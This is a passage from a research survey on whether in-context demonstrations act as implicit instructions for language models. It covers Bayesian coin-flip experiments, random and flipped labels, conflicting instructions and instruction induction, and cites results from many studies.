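### Discounting older flips

To find out how models combine flips, Gupta and colleagues gave them sequences in which the coin changed halfway. The first 50 flips came from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and the next 50 from one with a 25% chance. They then fitted a version of Bayesian updating to the models' probabilities. It keeps two running totals, α for heads and β for tails, and after each flip it updates them as follows:

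α ← γα + 1 if the flip was heads, otherwise γα

β ← γβ + 1 if the flip was tails, otherwise γβ

The predicted probability of heads is α / (α + β). If γ is 1, every flip counts equally, and this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin of fixed bias. If γ is less than 1, each flip counts for less as new ones arrive.

For example, suppose both totals start at 1 and the prompt shows heads and then tails. With γ = 1, the predicted probability of heads returns to 0.50. With γ = 0.47, it falls to 0.36, because the more recent tails outweighs the earlier heads. In the long run, the flips' weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of recent flips that influence the prediction.

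| Model | γ, base | Flips remembered | γ, post-trained | Flips remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

In two of these three pairs, the post-trained model had the shorter memory. Mistral-7B is a clear exception, so the data don't support a general rule.

Giving older flips less weight could explain why 100 flips weren't enough. If Llama-3.1-8B applied the same discount to a coin that stayed at 20%, its prediction would typically be off by about 0.10 however many flips it saw. The post-trained version would be off by about 0.24. Counting all 100 flips equally would give a typical error of about 0.04. The two model estimates are extrapolations, because Gupta and colleagues fitted γ to a coin that changed. Giving recent flips more weight makes sense for such a coin, so a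 γ below 1 isn't necessarily a mistake.

The discount is also one way the order of the demonstrations can affect the output. With a memory of two flips, a model's prediction would vary a lot depending on whether the list ended in heads or tails.

### Later studies of coins and belief updating

A more recent coin experiment suggests that larger models have a different problem. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven post-trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion weights. They showed each model 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, and had it predict the next flip by choosing between two options. They read the probabilities of the option letters, swapping the options' positions to cancel any preference for the first or second. They compared the results with the ideal prediction for someone with no initial opinion about the coin.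 After 75 heads in 100 flips, for example, the ideal probability of heads is 76/102, or about 0.75.

The models' predictions generally moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases. But the smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' predictions often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The smaller models could also give visibly different predictions when the whole list of flips appeared in a single prompt than when the flips arrived one at a time.

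BayesBench never states the coin's bias in the prompt, but another of its tasks bears on whether demonstrations make a statement redundant. The models read about four types of film viewer, saw one viewer's ratings, and predicted how that viewer would rate another film. Larger models identified the viewer's type more accurately, but their predicted ratings didn't reliably improve. The predictions sometimes improved when the question named the type that the model considered most likely. If the ratings had acted as an implicit statement of the type, naming it should have changed little once the evidence was clear.

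The models in BayesBench date from 2024. For newer ones, the best evidence comes from Filbry and colleagues, who invented classes of proteins with random properties. Their prompts gave the prior probability of each class, how likely each class was to produce each test result, and the results so far. The model had to give probabilities for eight classes. The answers were nearly exact when the models reasoned and poor when they didn't. Without reasoning, even the newer models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, often picked the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability.

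These results are encouraging about what models can work out, but they concern probabilities that the models wrote down. They are closer to the written percentages in Meister and colleagues' coin test than to Gupta and colleagues' next-token probabilities. For a model that reasons before answering, the next-token probability of the answer isn't very informative anyway. If r stands for a possible piece of reasoning, then

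P(y | c, x) = Σ P(r | c, x) P(y | c, x, r),

where the sum runs over all possible r. Once the reasoning has ended with "so I'll guess heads", the probability of "heads" is close to 1 whatever the coin's bias. The spread is in which piece of reasoning the model happens to produce. To compare demonstrations with an instruction in such a model, one has to run each prompt many times and count the answers.

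Probabilities that a model writes down are also noisy. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about related future events and checked whether the answers obeyed basic rules, such as giving the same probability to two descriptions of one event. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An experimenter would normally put the demonstrations and the instruction in separate conversations, so this inconsistency alone could produce a gap between the written probabilities.

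Training can also bring next-token probabilities closer to the Bayesian ideal. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend one of three flights after seeing which flights a user chose in earlier rounds. The version trained on an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations matched that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' actual choices. Without either kind of training, the model was near chance.

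Even when these two models made the ideal recommendation, one matched the ideal assistant's probabilities more closely. The KL divergence from those probabilities was 0.10 for the model trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations and 0.26 for the other. (The researchers adjusted the ideal assistant's decisiveness to suit the models, which put more probability on their top choice than it did.) How a model turns examples into probabilities therefore depends partly on its training, so a gap between demonstrations and instructions in one model might disappear in another of the same size.

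### Matching a spread of answers

Some tasks have a correct distribution of answers rather than a single correct answer. If 40% of a group agree with a statement, a model that simulates the group should say "agree" about 40% of the time. Meister and colleagues tested this with surveys on politics, global issues and interest in books. One prompt only described the group, for example as Democrats. Another also included the five most similar survey questions and how the group had answered them. They measured the total variation distance between the model's answer distribution and the group's real one.

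Adding the five questions improved the match for every model except GPT-3.5. In the book survey, models given only the description predicted on average that 25% of Democrats would be very likely to read a given book and 13% very unlikely. The real figures were 12% and 33%. The models had apparently relied on a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers, and examples of real answers reduced the error considerably.

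The second prompt contained the description as well as the examples, so this isn't quite a comparison of demonstrations with an instruction. The examples were also unusual because each gave percentages for a whole group instead of one person's answer. Still, the result shows that the word "Democrats" and a sample of Democrats' opinions can lead a model to different distributions. The two prompts would be equivalent only if the description included much of the information in the answers.

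The way a model expresses its answers made a large difference here too. Averaged over both kinds of prompt and all the surveys, GPT-4's written percentages were 0.229 from the real answers. Its next-token probabilities were 0.550 away, worse than giving every option the same probability (0.363), and tended to concentrate on one or two options. An experimenter who read only the next-token probabilities could conclude that the model had little information about the group, whether the prompt described the group or gave examples.

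Post-training may be one reason for such concentrated probabilities. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets with known answer distributions. Given only a description, the base models had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.083 from the correct distribution, compared with 0.228 for the post-trained models. The base model was closer in 20 of the 21 model-dataset pairs, and the exception was Llama on a task about random draws from an urn. Post-training also helped with Gupta and colleagues' coins, but not with their dice.

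These figures overstate the base models' performance, because Sorensen and colleagues first renormalised the probabilities over the valid answers. Before that, only about half of the base models' probability was on valid answers. A base model may predict well how opinions divide and still not treat the description as a request to choose one of the options.

In another experiment, Sorensen and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison. They wrote 22 tasks, each with many possible answers that a program could check, and gave each model a description of the task, three examples, or both. Each model produced 100 outputs per task. The table gives the average number of distinct valid outputs.

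| Prompt | Base | Post-trained | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Both | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

For base models, three examples were far more useful than the description. With the description alone, fewer than 20% of their outputs were valid. More than 70% of post-trained models' outputs were valid even without examples, but many were duplicates. Examples nearly doubled the number of distinct valid outputs, so they affected the spread of answers even when most outputs were already valid.

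The last column comes from base models that Sorensen and colleagues trained further on a large collection of tasks. Each training text usually had a description, followed by many example outputs in random order. The models had to predict every output, so they learned to rely on the description for the first one and to adjust to the examples after that. This almost closed the gap between the two kinds of prompt, which gave 5.8 and 37.2 usable outputs in the base models and 36.7 and 42.1 after the training. This result is the most favourable to the hypothesis of those here, but it again depends on training. It also compares only the number of usable outputs, so if the task were to name an animal, one prompt might produce 40 birds and the other 40 fish, and they would still match.

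The same study shows that models with similar accuracy can assign very different probabilities to the correct answers. Two versions of Gemma had to predict one person's survey answers from a description of the task and up to 21 of the person's earlier answers. The base version was right 42.1% of the time and the post-trained version 40.4%. But their average losses, the negative logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the person's real answers, were 1.50 and 4.10, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 22% and 1.7%. However, this example compares two models rather than two prompts for one model.

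### Long answers

When answers run to several paragraphs, the distance between the output probabilities can be large for some tokens and negligible for others. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) measured this distance token by token. They used URIAL, a prompt that makes a base model behave like a chat assistant. It contains rules about being helpful and well organised, followed by three example answers that open with a greeting and usually proceed in numbered steps.

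Zhao and colleagues took 25 questions with ready-made answers and fed each answer, one token at a time, to the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2. At every position, they computed the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the URIAL prompt. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and then dropped to about zero. They also compared the original model with two versions that they had fine-tuned instead of prompting, one on three examples and one on 4,000. The divergence did not settle at zero for either version, and it was larger for the one trained on 4,000 examples.

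It would be easy to conclude that the prompt affects only the opening of an answer, but the method makes its later effect look small. All the versions read the same ready-made answer, which GPT-4 Turbo had written in the style of an assistant. After a few tokens, the answer itself shows the model what style to continue in, so the prompt has little left to add. Left to itself, the base model might have started quite differently. The KL divergence between whole answers is

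KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ E[KL(P(· | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))],

where the sum runs over positions t and the average E is over openings that P itself would write. Zhao and colleagues' openings came from neither of the distributions they compared, so adding up their values wouldn't give this quantity.

A difference in the first token alone can make the distributions over whole answers very different. If a prompt raises the probability of starting with "Hello" from 5% to 80%, the total variation distance between those distributions is at least 0.75, even if every later token has the same probabilities given the preceding text. Averaging over tokens can hide this. For example, a divergence of 2 nats at each of the first five tokens and zero at the next 195 averages only 0.05 nats per token. Comparisons of demonstrations with an instruction on long answers should therefore report the distance at each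 position.

It's also unclear how much of the effect came from the demonstrations, since the URIAL prompt contains rules too. The demonstrations did more than the rules to improve answer quality, which Zhao and colleagues measured with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Adding the rules hardly changed Mistral's scores, while adding examples steadily raised its score on the first part. Giving the model only the answers from the three examples worked almost as well as giving it the complete examples (6.94 against 6.99), so it seems to have learned mostly style from them. But the researchers didn't report the KL divergence for the rules and the examples separately, and a prompt can change the probabilities without changing the grade.

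With up to about 50 examples, fine-tuning Mistral and putting the same number of examples in the prompt gave almost identical scores on the first part of MT-Bench, but they changed the next-token probabilities in clearly different ways. Fine-tuning on just three examples moved the probabilities away from the base model's throughout the answer, while prompting did so only at the start.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B. They compared the model's token probabilities with and without demonstrations on 100 conversations. As a control, they also compared two prompts with different demonstrations, which gives a baseline for how much the probabilities vary with the choice of demonstrations.

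Both comparisons showed a large divergence at the start of the user's question, which faded as the question went on. This divergence can't be specific to the task, because it also appeared between two sets of demonstrations for the same task. Adding demonstrations greatly changed the probabilities at the separator (the few tokens that mark the end of the question and the start of the answer), but exchanging one set for another changed them little. The first tokens of the answer followed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that the separator is where the model stores the task it has learned from the demonstrations.

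They used this to make generation faster. Their method keeps the demonstrations in the prompt for the first ten tokens of the answer and then removes them. It also copies the model's early-layer internal state at the separator from the run with demonstrations to the run without them. This was up to about five times as fast as keeping the demonstrations throughout, and the answers scored higher. The demonstrations' text was evidently unnecessary after the first ten tokens, but their influence may still have been necessary, and the copied state could have carried it.

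The same design could test the implicit-instruction hypothesis if a written instruction replaced one of the two sets of demonstrations. A large divergence at the separator and in the first tokens of the answer would count against the hypothesis, even if the rest of the answer matched almost perfectly.

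## What happens when the demonstrations or the instruction are wrong, or contradict each other?

In most of the comparisons so far, the demonstrations and the instruction both conveyed the right task. If demonstrations act as an implicit instruction, corrupting them should have the same effect as corrupting the instruction. Film reviews with swapped labels imply the task "give the opposite of the sentiment", so a model given them should start to label positive reviews as negative. An instruction for a different task should also mislead the model. When the demonstrations and the instruction disagree, the answer should depend on how strongly each one indicates its task.

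The hypothesis is only that the demonstrations and the matching instruction have the same effect. A model that ignores the swapped labels doesn't refute it, because the model might also ignore an instruction to give the opposite sentiment. A proper test would corrupt both kinds of prompt in the same way and give them to the same model, but most of the experiments corrupted only one kind.

### Random labels

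Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, kept the inputs of the demonstrations and replaced each label with a random draw from the permitted labels. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, usually with 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 points on multiple-choice questions. For nearly every model, scores fell by at most 5 points, and demonstrations with random labels were still much better than none.

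Changing the inputs or the set of labels did more harm, so Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the labels, the type of input and the format. On this view, demonstrations act as an incomplete implicit instruction, something like "label these sentences from the financial news positive, neutral or negative", and the model relies on its training to match each sentence to a label. The words "positive" and "negative" nearly name the task by themselves. This would also explain why extra demonstrations did so little. Scores hardly rose beyond eight demonstrations, and random labels lowered them by 0.8 to 1.6 points for almost every number of demonstrations from 4 to 32.

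But a model could use the labels and still show this pattern. In a two-label task, about half of the random labels are correct. Correct labels are evidence for the ordinary task and wrong ones for the reversed task, so on average they cancel out. A Bayesian model would then rely on its prior, which strongly favours the ordinary task, and its accuracy would remain high. GPT-2 and two of the other models also had little accuracy to lose. On many of the classification datasets, they did no better than guessing even with correct labels, at least when Min and colleagues scored the answers in the usual way.

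Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when the probabilities change a lot, so Kossen and colleagues (2023) examined both. They found that predictions almost always depended on the labels in the prompt.

Pan and colleagues (2023) proposed a distinction that helps explain the disagreement. *Task recognition* means identifying a task the model already knows, which is possible even if the labels are wrong. *Task learning* means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. To test for task learning, they replaced the labels with digits or other symbols, so that the model could learn what each symbol stood for only from the pairings. Task recognition didn't improve much with larger models or more demonstrations, but task learning did. The implicit-instruction hypothesis fits task recognition better than task learning, just as it fits translation in GPT-3.

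### Flipped labels

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes demonstrations that contradict what the model learned in training from demonstrations that contradict each other. Random labels create both kinds of conflict. Flipped labels are a cleaner test of the first kind, because they are consistent with each other and all fit the same unusual task.

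Wei and colleagues (2023) found that a model's ability to follow flipped labels depends on its size. According to Krishna Kumar's summary in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), models the size of GPT-3 can eventually adopt the reversed mapping, but smaller ones can't. Wei and colleagues also found that instruction tuning made models rely more on the labels' ordinary meanings.

Krishna Kumar repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Each prompt also contained an ordinary instruction, such as a request to classify a review as POS or NEG, which the flipped demonstrations contradicted. The most detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy on film reviews from the SST-2 dataset was 90.4% with the instruction alone, 92.5% with eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. Even with the flipped demonstrations, the model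 gave the reversed label only 52.6% of the time.

The model could reach 52.6% by being almost undecided about every review, or by confidently reversing the labels on half of them and labeling the rest normally. Krishna Kumar recorded only which label the model chose, so we can't tell which happened without the output probabilities.

The paper's "semantic override rate" is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both. It therefore can't support the paper's main claim, that models never override the meanings of labels. The rate at which answers match the flipped labels is more informative, and it suggests that the model followed the flipped demonstrations partially on some tasks and hardly at all on others. On news topics, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of answers matched the flipped labels,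 so most of the wrong answers matched neither label.

One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that flipped labels act as an instruction to reverse the answer. On QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, eight flipped demonstrations raised accuracy from 40.6% without demonstrations to 71.6%, whereas an instruction to reverse the answer should have lowered it. Correct demonstrations raised accuracy to 78.4%.

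However, eight demonstrations may be far too few to outweigh the model's prior for the ordinary task, which is probably very strong for words like "positive". On the sentiment tasks, one flipped demonstration lowered the score by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the effect was still growing.

### Label space, format and discrimination

Min and colleagues used models without instruction tuning and took the most probable permitted label as the answer. In ordinary use, a chat model writes its own reply, which may not contain a valid label. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, asked how much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from fixing such replies.

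They sorted every reply into one of three groups. A reply could be outside the label space, such as "neutral" when the only options were positive and negative. It could have the right meaning in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise, such as "none-entailment" instead of "non-entailment". Or it could be valid, whether or not it was correct. They then compared each model's replies with and without five demonstrations, and divided the gain in accuracy into three parts:

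- *Label space* is the gain from replies that were outside the label space and became valid and correct, minus any losses in the other direction.
- *Format* is the same calculation for replies that were in the wrong form.
- *Discrimination* is the gain from replies that were valid both times but changed from wrong to right, minus those that changed from right to wrong.

The table shows averages, in percentage points, over nine classification datasets (seven for Llama 2). The last two columns give the total gain from demonstrations with correct labels and from demonstrations in which every label was wrong.

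| Model | Label space | Format | Discrimination | Total, correct labels | Total, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 19.3 | 18.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 17.0 | 13.1 |

By definition, the three parts should add up to the total gain, but the published figures fall short by up to 4 points, so the division is approximate. Even so, discrimination clearly contributed little on average. Label space and format account for nearly all of the gain, and wrong labels hardly affected either. With wrong labels, the share of replies that became valid fell from 18.7% to 18.3% for ChatGPT and from 13.8% to 11.2% for Mistral.

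Long and colleagues suggest that this explains why wrong labels did so little harm in earlier work. It can't fully explain the results of Min and colleagues, whose models had to choose a permitted label and so couldn't give an invalid reply. It's a better explanation for chat models, which can lose marks for invalid replies.

Some effects were also larger than the averages. On TREC, which sorts questions into six types, wrong labels lowered the four models' scores by 9 to 15 points. On tasks with two labels, a wrong label is always the opposite one, so the labels in these demonstrations were flipped rather than random. On film reviews, the flipped labels barely affected ChatGPT, whose gain fell from 4.4 to 3.8 points, but they turned GPT-3.5 Instruct's gain of 5.6 points into a loss of 5.0. Generalising from one model to another is therefore risky, even when both come from the same company.

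The discrimination score can be near zero even when the demonstrations change the model's judgements. Among ChatGPT's valid replies, 13.1% changed from wrong to right and 10.4% from right to wrong, so the two nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because Long and colleagues sampled the replies at random from the model's output distribution. They didn't report how often the answers changed when the same prompt was run twice.

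### Demonstrations compared with a detailed instruction

If demonstrations mainly convey the permitted labels and the format, one sentence listing the labels should have the same effect. Long and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Please assign a label from ['entailment', 'non-entailment']" to the short instruction already in every prompt. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

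| Model | Short instruction | With list of labels | With five demonstrations | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 54.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 58.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.1 | 63.2 | 73.9 | 74.8 |

For three of the four models, listing the labels helped almost exactly as much as giving demonstrations. Adding demonstrations to the list helped little more, except in Mistral, which improved by 3 points. This is some of the best evidence that demonstrations can stand in for an instruction, specifically the part that lists the labels. Llama 2, the exception, still gave invalid replies 13% of the time with the list, compared with 3% after demonstrations. It may have been bad at following the instruction.

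The match is in average accuracy, the weakest of the four claims, and it's less close on individual datasets. GPT-3.5 Instruct did 8 points better with demonstrations than with the list on WNLI, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 6 points worse on news topics. Two prompts with the same output distribution would have the same expected accuracy on every dataset.

Demonstrations can also mislead a model in a way that an instruction wouldn't, even when every label is correct. When Long and colleagues chose the five examples most similar to each query, accuracy rose, because similar inputs tend to have the same label and the models tended to follow it. They then chose the most similar examples only from classes other than the query's. Each demonstration was still a correct solution to the task, but ChatGPT's accuracy was 17.5 points lower than with no demonstrations.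 Llama 2 and Mistral lost 15.3 and 12.5 points, while GPT-3.5 Instruct gained 4.5. Leaving the right label out of the prompt caused part of the drop. But the result also suggests that the models copied labels from examples resembling the query, which someone who had understood the demonstrations as an instruction wouldn't do.

### Wrong instructions

Early experiments suggested that the meaning of instructions had little effect on how well models performed. Webson and Pavlick (2022) found that irrelevant or deliberately misleading prompts could work as well as good ones. But they mostly trained the models on a few labelled examples with each prompt, so the models could learn the task from the examples even if the prompt didn't help. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) reported that task definitions can be compressed a great deal, and that some kinds of content in them matter far more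 than others. If the meaning of instructions matters so little, showing that demonstrations act like instructions would be a modest result.

These findings are now mainly of historical interest, at least for larger models. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave five sizes of Qwen3.5 unusual instructions for familiar tasks. The models had to choose a wrong multiple-choice option, name the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. Among the items a model got right under the normal instruction, the researchers counted how often it gave the same answer again, ignoring the new instruction. The table shows this failure rate in per cent for one dataset per task.

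| Qwen3.5 model | Wrong option (science questions) | Opposite sentiment (film reviews) | Doubled answer (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 80 | 94 | 61 |
| 2B | 92 | 84 | 22 |
| 4B | 36 | 37 | 20 |
| 9B | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| 27B | 0.5 | 9 | 18 |

The smallest models nearly always did the familiar task on the first two datasets, regardless of the instruction, while the largest usually followed it. On arithmetic, however, the 27B model failed more often than the 9B model to double the answer. The arithmetic figures for the two smallest models are based on only about a dozen problems, because those models got so few right in the first place. All of the models answered without reasoning first, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

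Wording still mattered for mid-sized models. When asked to give the opposite sentiment for financial news sentences, the 9B model failed to do so 57% of the time on average, but the standard deviation across three wordings was 47 points. It must have almost always followed the instruction under one wording and almost never under another. When results vary this much with wording, we can learn very little from a single wording about whether instructions and demonstrations have the same effect.

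Two of these unusual instructions describe tasks that the wrong-label experiments demonstrated with examples. Flipped labels demonstrate giving the opposite sentiment, and always-wrong answers demonstrate answering multiple-choice questions incorrectly. Min and colleagues tested always-wrong answers on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, it kept 97% of the benefit of correct demonstrations, so the wrong answers didn't lead it to answer incorrectly. The smallest Qwen models mostly didn't follow the written instruction to do so. Larger models follow unusual instructions more often, and Wei and colleagues found that they also follow flipped labels more readily.

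The similarity is only weak evidence for the implicit-instruction hypothesis. The models, datasets and years all differ, and a model with a strong tendency to do the familiar task would do it under almost any prompt. A more convincing test would give one model the flipped demonstrations and the request for the opposite sentiment in separate prompts, then compare its output probabilities on the same reviews.

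### A wrong definition with right examples

When an instruction and demonstrations in the same prompt disagree, the model's output shows which has more influence. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*. They trained versions of T5, a model from before the chat era, on 1,462 tasks with written definitions. On new tasks, they replaced the correct definition with one from another task chosen at random, then added either two correct examples or none.

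Without examples, the version with 3 billion weights scored 40.1% on judging whether one text follows from another when it had the right definition, and 1.2% when it had a wrong one, so the definition clearly affected its answers. With two correct examples, the wrong definition did much less damage, and the score was 28.3%.

Gu and colleagues concluded that a wrong definition with right examples mostly works better than a right definition alone. In their results for the six categories scored by exact match, however, the wrong definition with two examples did better in three categories and worse in three, averaging 40.1% against 39.8% for the right definition alone. In these categories, the two examples therefore helped about as much as the right definition, even when paired with a wrong one.

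The definition still affected the model's performance when the model also had examples. Replacing the right definition with a wrong one lowered the score by an average of 12 points. The drop was 15 points in the larger version, which has 11 billion weights, so that version depended on definitions at least as much. Shuffling the words of the definition did a lot of harm without examples but hardly mattered with them.

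This conflict was easy to resolve, however, because a definition from a random task often doesn't fit the input at all. If the definition asks for the answer to a question and the input contains no question, the examples are clearly the better guide. In the capitals example, a harder conflict would pair an instruction to name the largest city with demonstrations that give capitals, because both tasks make sense for every country.

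### Instructions against repeated demonstrations

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) sets up conflicts of this harder kind. A user tells the model, for example, to always produce a particular token, answer in a particular language or adopt a persona. The conversation then contains up to 50 assistant replies, written in advance by the researchers, that follow a different pattern. The researchers test whether the model's next reply follows the instruction or the pattern.

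Across 13 models and 16 instructions, the average rate at which a model followed the instruction over conflicting demonstrations ranged from 1% to 99%. This rate had little to do with how well the model did on standard tests. All the models faced the same conflicts, so the prompts can't explain the difference. The relative weight of instructions and demonstrations seems to depend on the model, probably because of its training. An experiment on a single model therefore can't settle which of the two is stronger in general.

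It is also unclear which answer is right. In the Bayesian account, enough contrary demonstrations should eventually outweigh an instruction that leaves any doubt. But here the instruction came from the user and the demonstrations were the assistant's own replies. Twenty replies that break the instruction might be evidence only that the assistant keeps making mistakes, and not evidence of what the user wants. A model that still follows the instruction after 50 of them may therefore be reasoning correctly. When a user supplies both the instruction and the examples, contrary examples are much better evidence that the instruction was badly worded.

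### One contrary sentence

A single sentence can sometimes reverse an instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) measured this in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, using the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They told the model to interpret one word as if it were another, then had it complete a sentence. They used 870 ordered pairs of words, and illustrate the results with "mouse" and "letter".

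Suppose the instruction is to interpret "mouse" as "letter", and the model has to complete "She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the". Averaged over all the word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("mouse" here) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("letter") from 18% to 2%. The researchers then inserted "The letter eats crumbs" between the instruction and the sentence to be completed. This uses "letter" to mean a mouse, the reverse of the instruction. After this one sentence, the model preferred "letter" again. In a repeat with 56 pairs and a slightly different instruction, such a sentence lowered the probability of the redefined word by about 40 percentage points and raised that of the ordinary word by about 50.

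An ordinary sentence could have a similar effect. When the instruction was to interpret "letter" as "mouse", the sentence "The mouse eats crumbs" was enough to make the model prefer "mouse" for the animal again. A sentence that used the words as instructed had little effect. Without an instruction, the inserted sentences had almost no effect.

Goworek and Dubossarsky infer that the model's output reflects how the sentence relates to the instruction, not either one separately. This would conflict with the additive formula, in which each piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever else is in the prompt. But they measured changes in probability, which can be misleading near zero. If "letter" has a probability of 0.01% and a sentence multiplies its odds by 20, the probability is still only 0.2%, and the sentence appears to have no effect. If an instruction has already raised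 the probability to 20%, the same sentence raises it to 83%. The results might therefore fit the additive formula better than they seem to, but checking this would require the log-odds.

Repetition may be a simpler explanation for both reversals. Models tend to repeat words that have recently appeared in the prompt, and in both cases the inserted sentence contained the word that gained probability. Repetition can't explain everything, because in one condition the inserted sentence contained "mouse" and the probability of "mouse" fell. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their experiment can't separate repetition from a change in how the model understands the words. The inserted sentences also aren't quite demonstrations in the usual sense, since they show a word in use instead of a query with its answer.

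### The effect of order

In both of these experiments, the contrary evidence came after the instruction, so it may have outweighed the instruction partly because it was more recent. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) shows how strong this effect can be when two instructions contradict each other. The study placed the instructions in realistic text, including a prompt from the system's operator, a user's request and a file the model had opened. Models followed the later instruction more than half of the time in 25 of the 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B followed the operator's earlier instruction 47% of the time when the two instructions appeared on their own, but only 15% of the time in the realistic setting.

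If a model usually follows the later of two conflicting instructions, it may also follow demonstrations over an earlier instruction just because they come later, and we would learn little about demonstrations themselves from that result. Researchers can control for this by testing every conflict in both orders. They can also replace the demonstrations with a second instruction that names the same conflicting task. If the demonstrations and the second instruction shift the output probabilities away from the first instruction by the same amount, that would be direct evidence that the demonstrations act as an instruction.

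## Can a model state the task it has inferred, and does the statement replace the demonstrations?

To test demonstrations against an instruction that names the same task, someone has to write the instruction. Researchers have usually done this themselves, but the model can do it too. If demonstrations act as an implicit instruction, a model that can put the instruction into words should be able to work from those words alone. This suggests a round trip:

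1. Show the model the demonstrations D and record its answers to new queries.
2. Show it D again and ask for the instruction behind them. Call its reply J.
3. In a fresh prompt, give it only J and the same queries, and compare the answers.

A full test would compare P(y | D, x) with P(y | J, x), but most studies have compared accuracy. Replacing the demonstrations with the model's own instruction can fail because the model writes a wrong instruction or because it doesn't apply a correct one.

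### An early round trip

Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, asked a model to state the task shown by five demonstrations. The prompt began "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs", listed the inputs with the friend's outputs, and ended with "The instruction was", which the model had to complete. The 24 tasks ranged from finding a word's first letter to translation and judging film reviews. Many wordings can describe the same task, so the researchers judged each instruction by the answers it produced. They gave the instruction, without demonstrations, to InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, and scored its answers to 100 new inputs.

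Instructions written by people scored 66.4 out of 100 on average. Those written by two older models, InstructGPT and the base model GPT-3, scored 43.6 and 6.5. Yet GPT-3 could do many of the tasks. Given five demonstrations, it averaged about 63 across the 24 tasks, compared with about 71 for InstructGPT. When asked for the instruction, GPT-3 often wrote "The friend's output was:", which is a reasonable way to continue the story in the prompt. It may have failed to treat the prompt as a request, so its low score is weak evidence that it hadn't inferred the task.

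InstructGPT's mistakes are more informative, because it sometimes misstated tasks it could do from demonstrations. It turned sentences into the passive with 100% accuracy from demonstrations, but 98% of the instructions it wrote for this task were only to reverse the subject and the object. Following them would turn "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors". It scored 83% on antonyms from demonstrations, but its most common instruction was "Reverse the input", and the model given that instruction spelled the words backwards.

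A wrong instruction could also produce correct answers. About a quarter of the instructions for forming plurals said to add "s" to each word, but the executing model often used its own knowledge of English to produce the correct plural anyway, in one case turning "life" into "lives". A high score from executing an instruction therefore doesn't prove that the instruction states the task correctly.

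In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) found that GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3 at stating simple rules for classifying text. In one test, GPT-3 couldn't state seven of the ten rules even after further training on correct explanations.

### Replacing a hundred demonstrations with a summary

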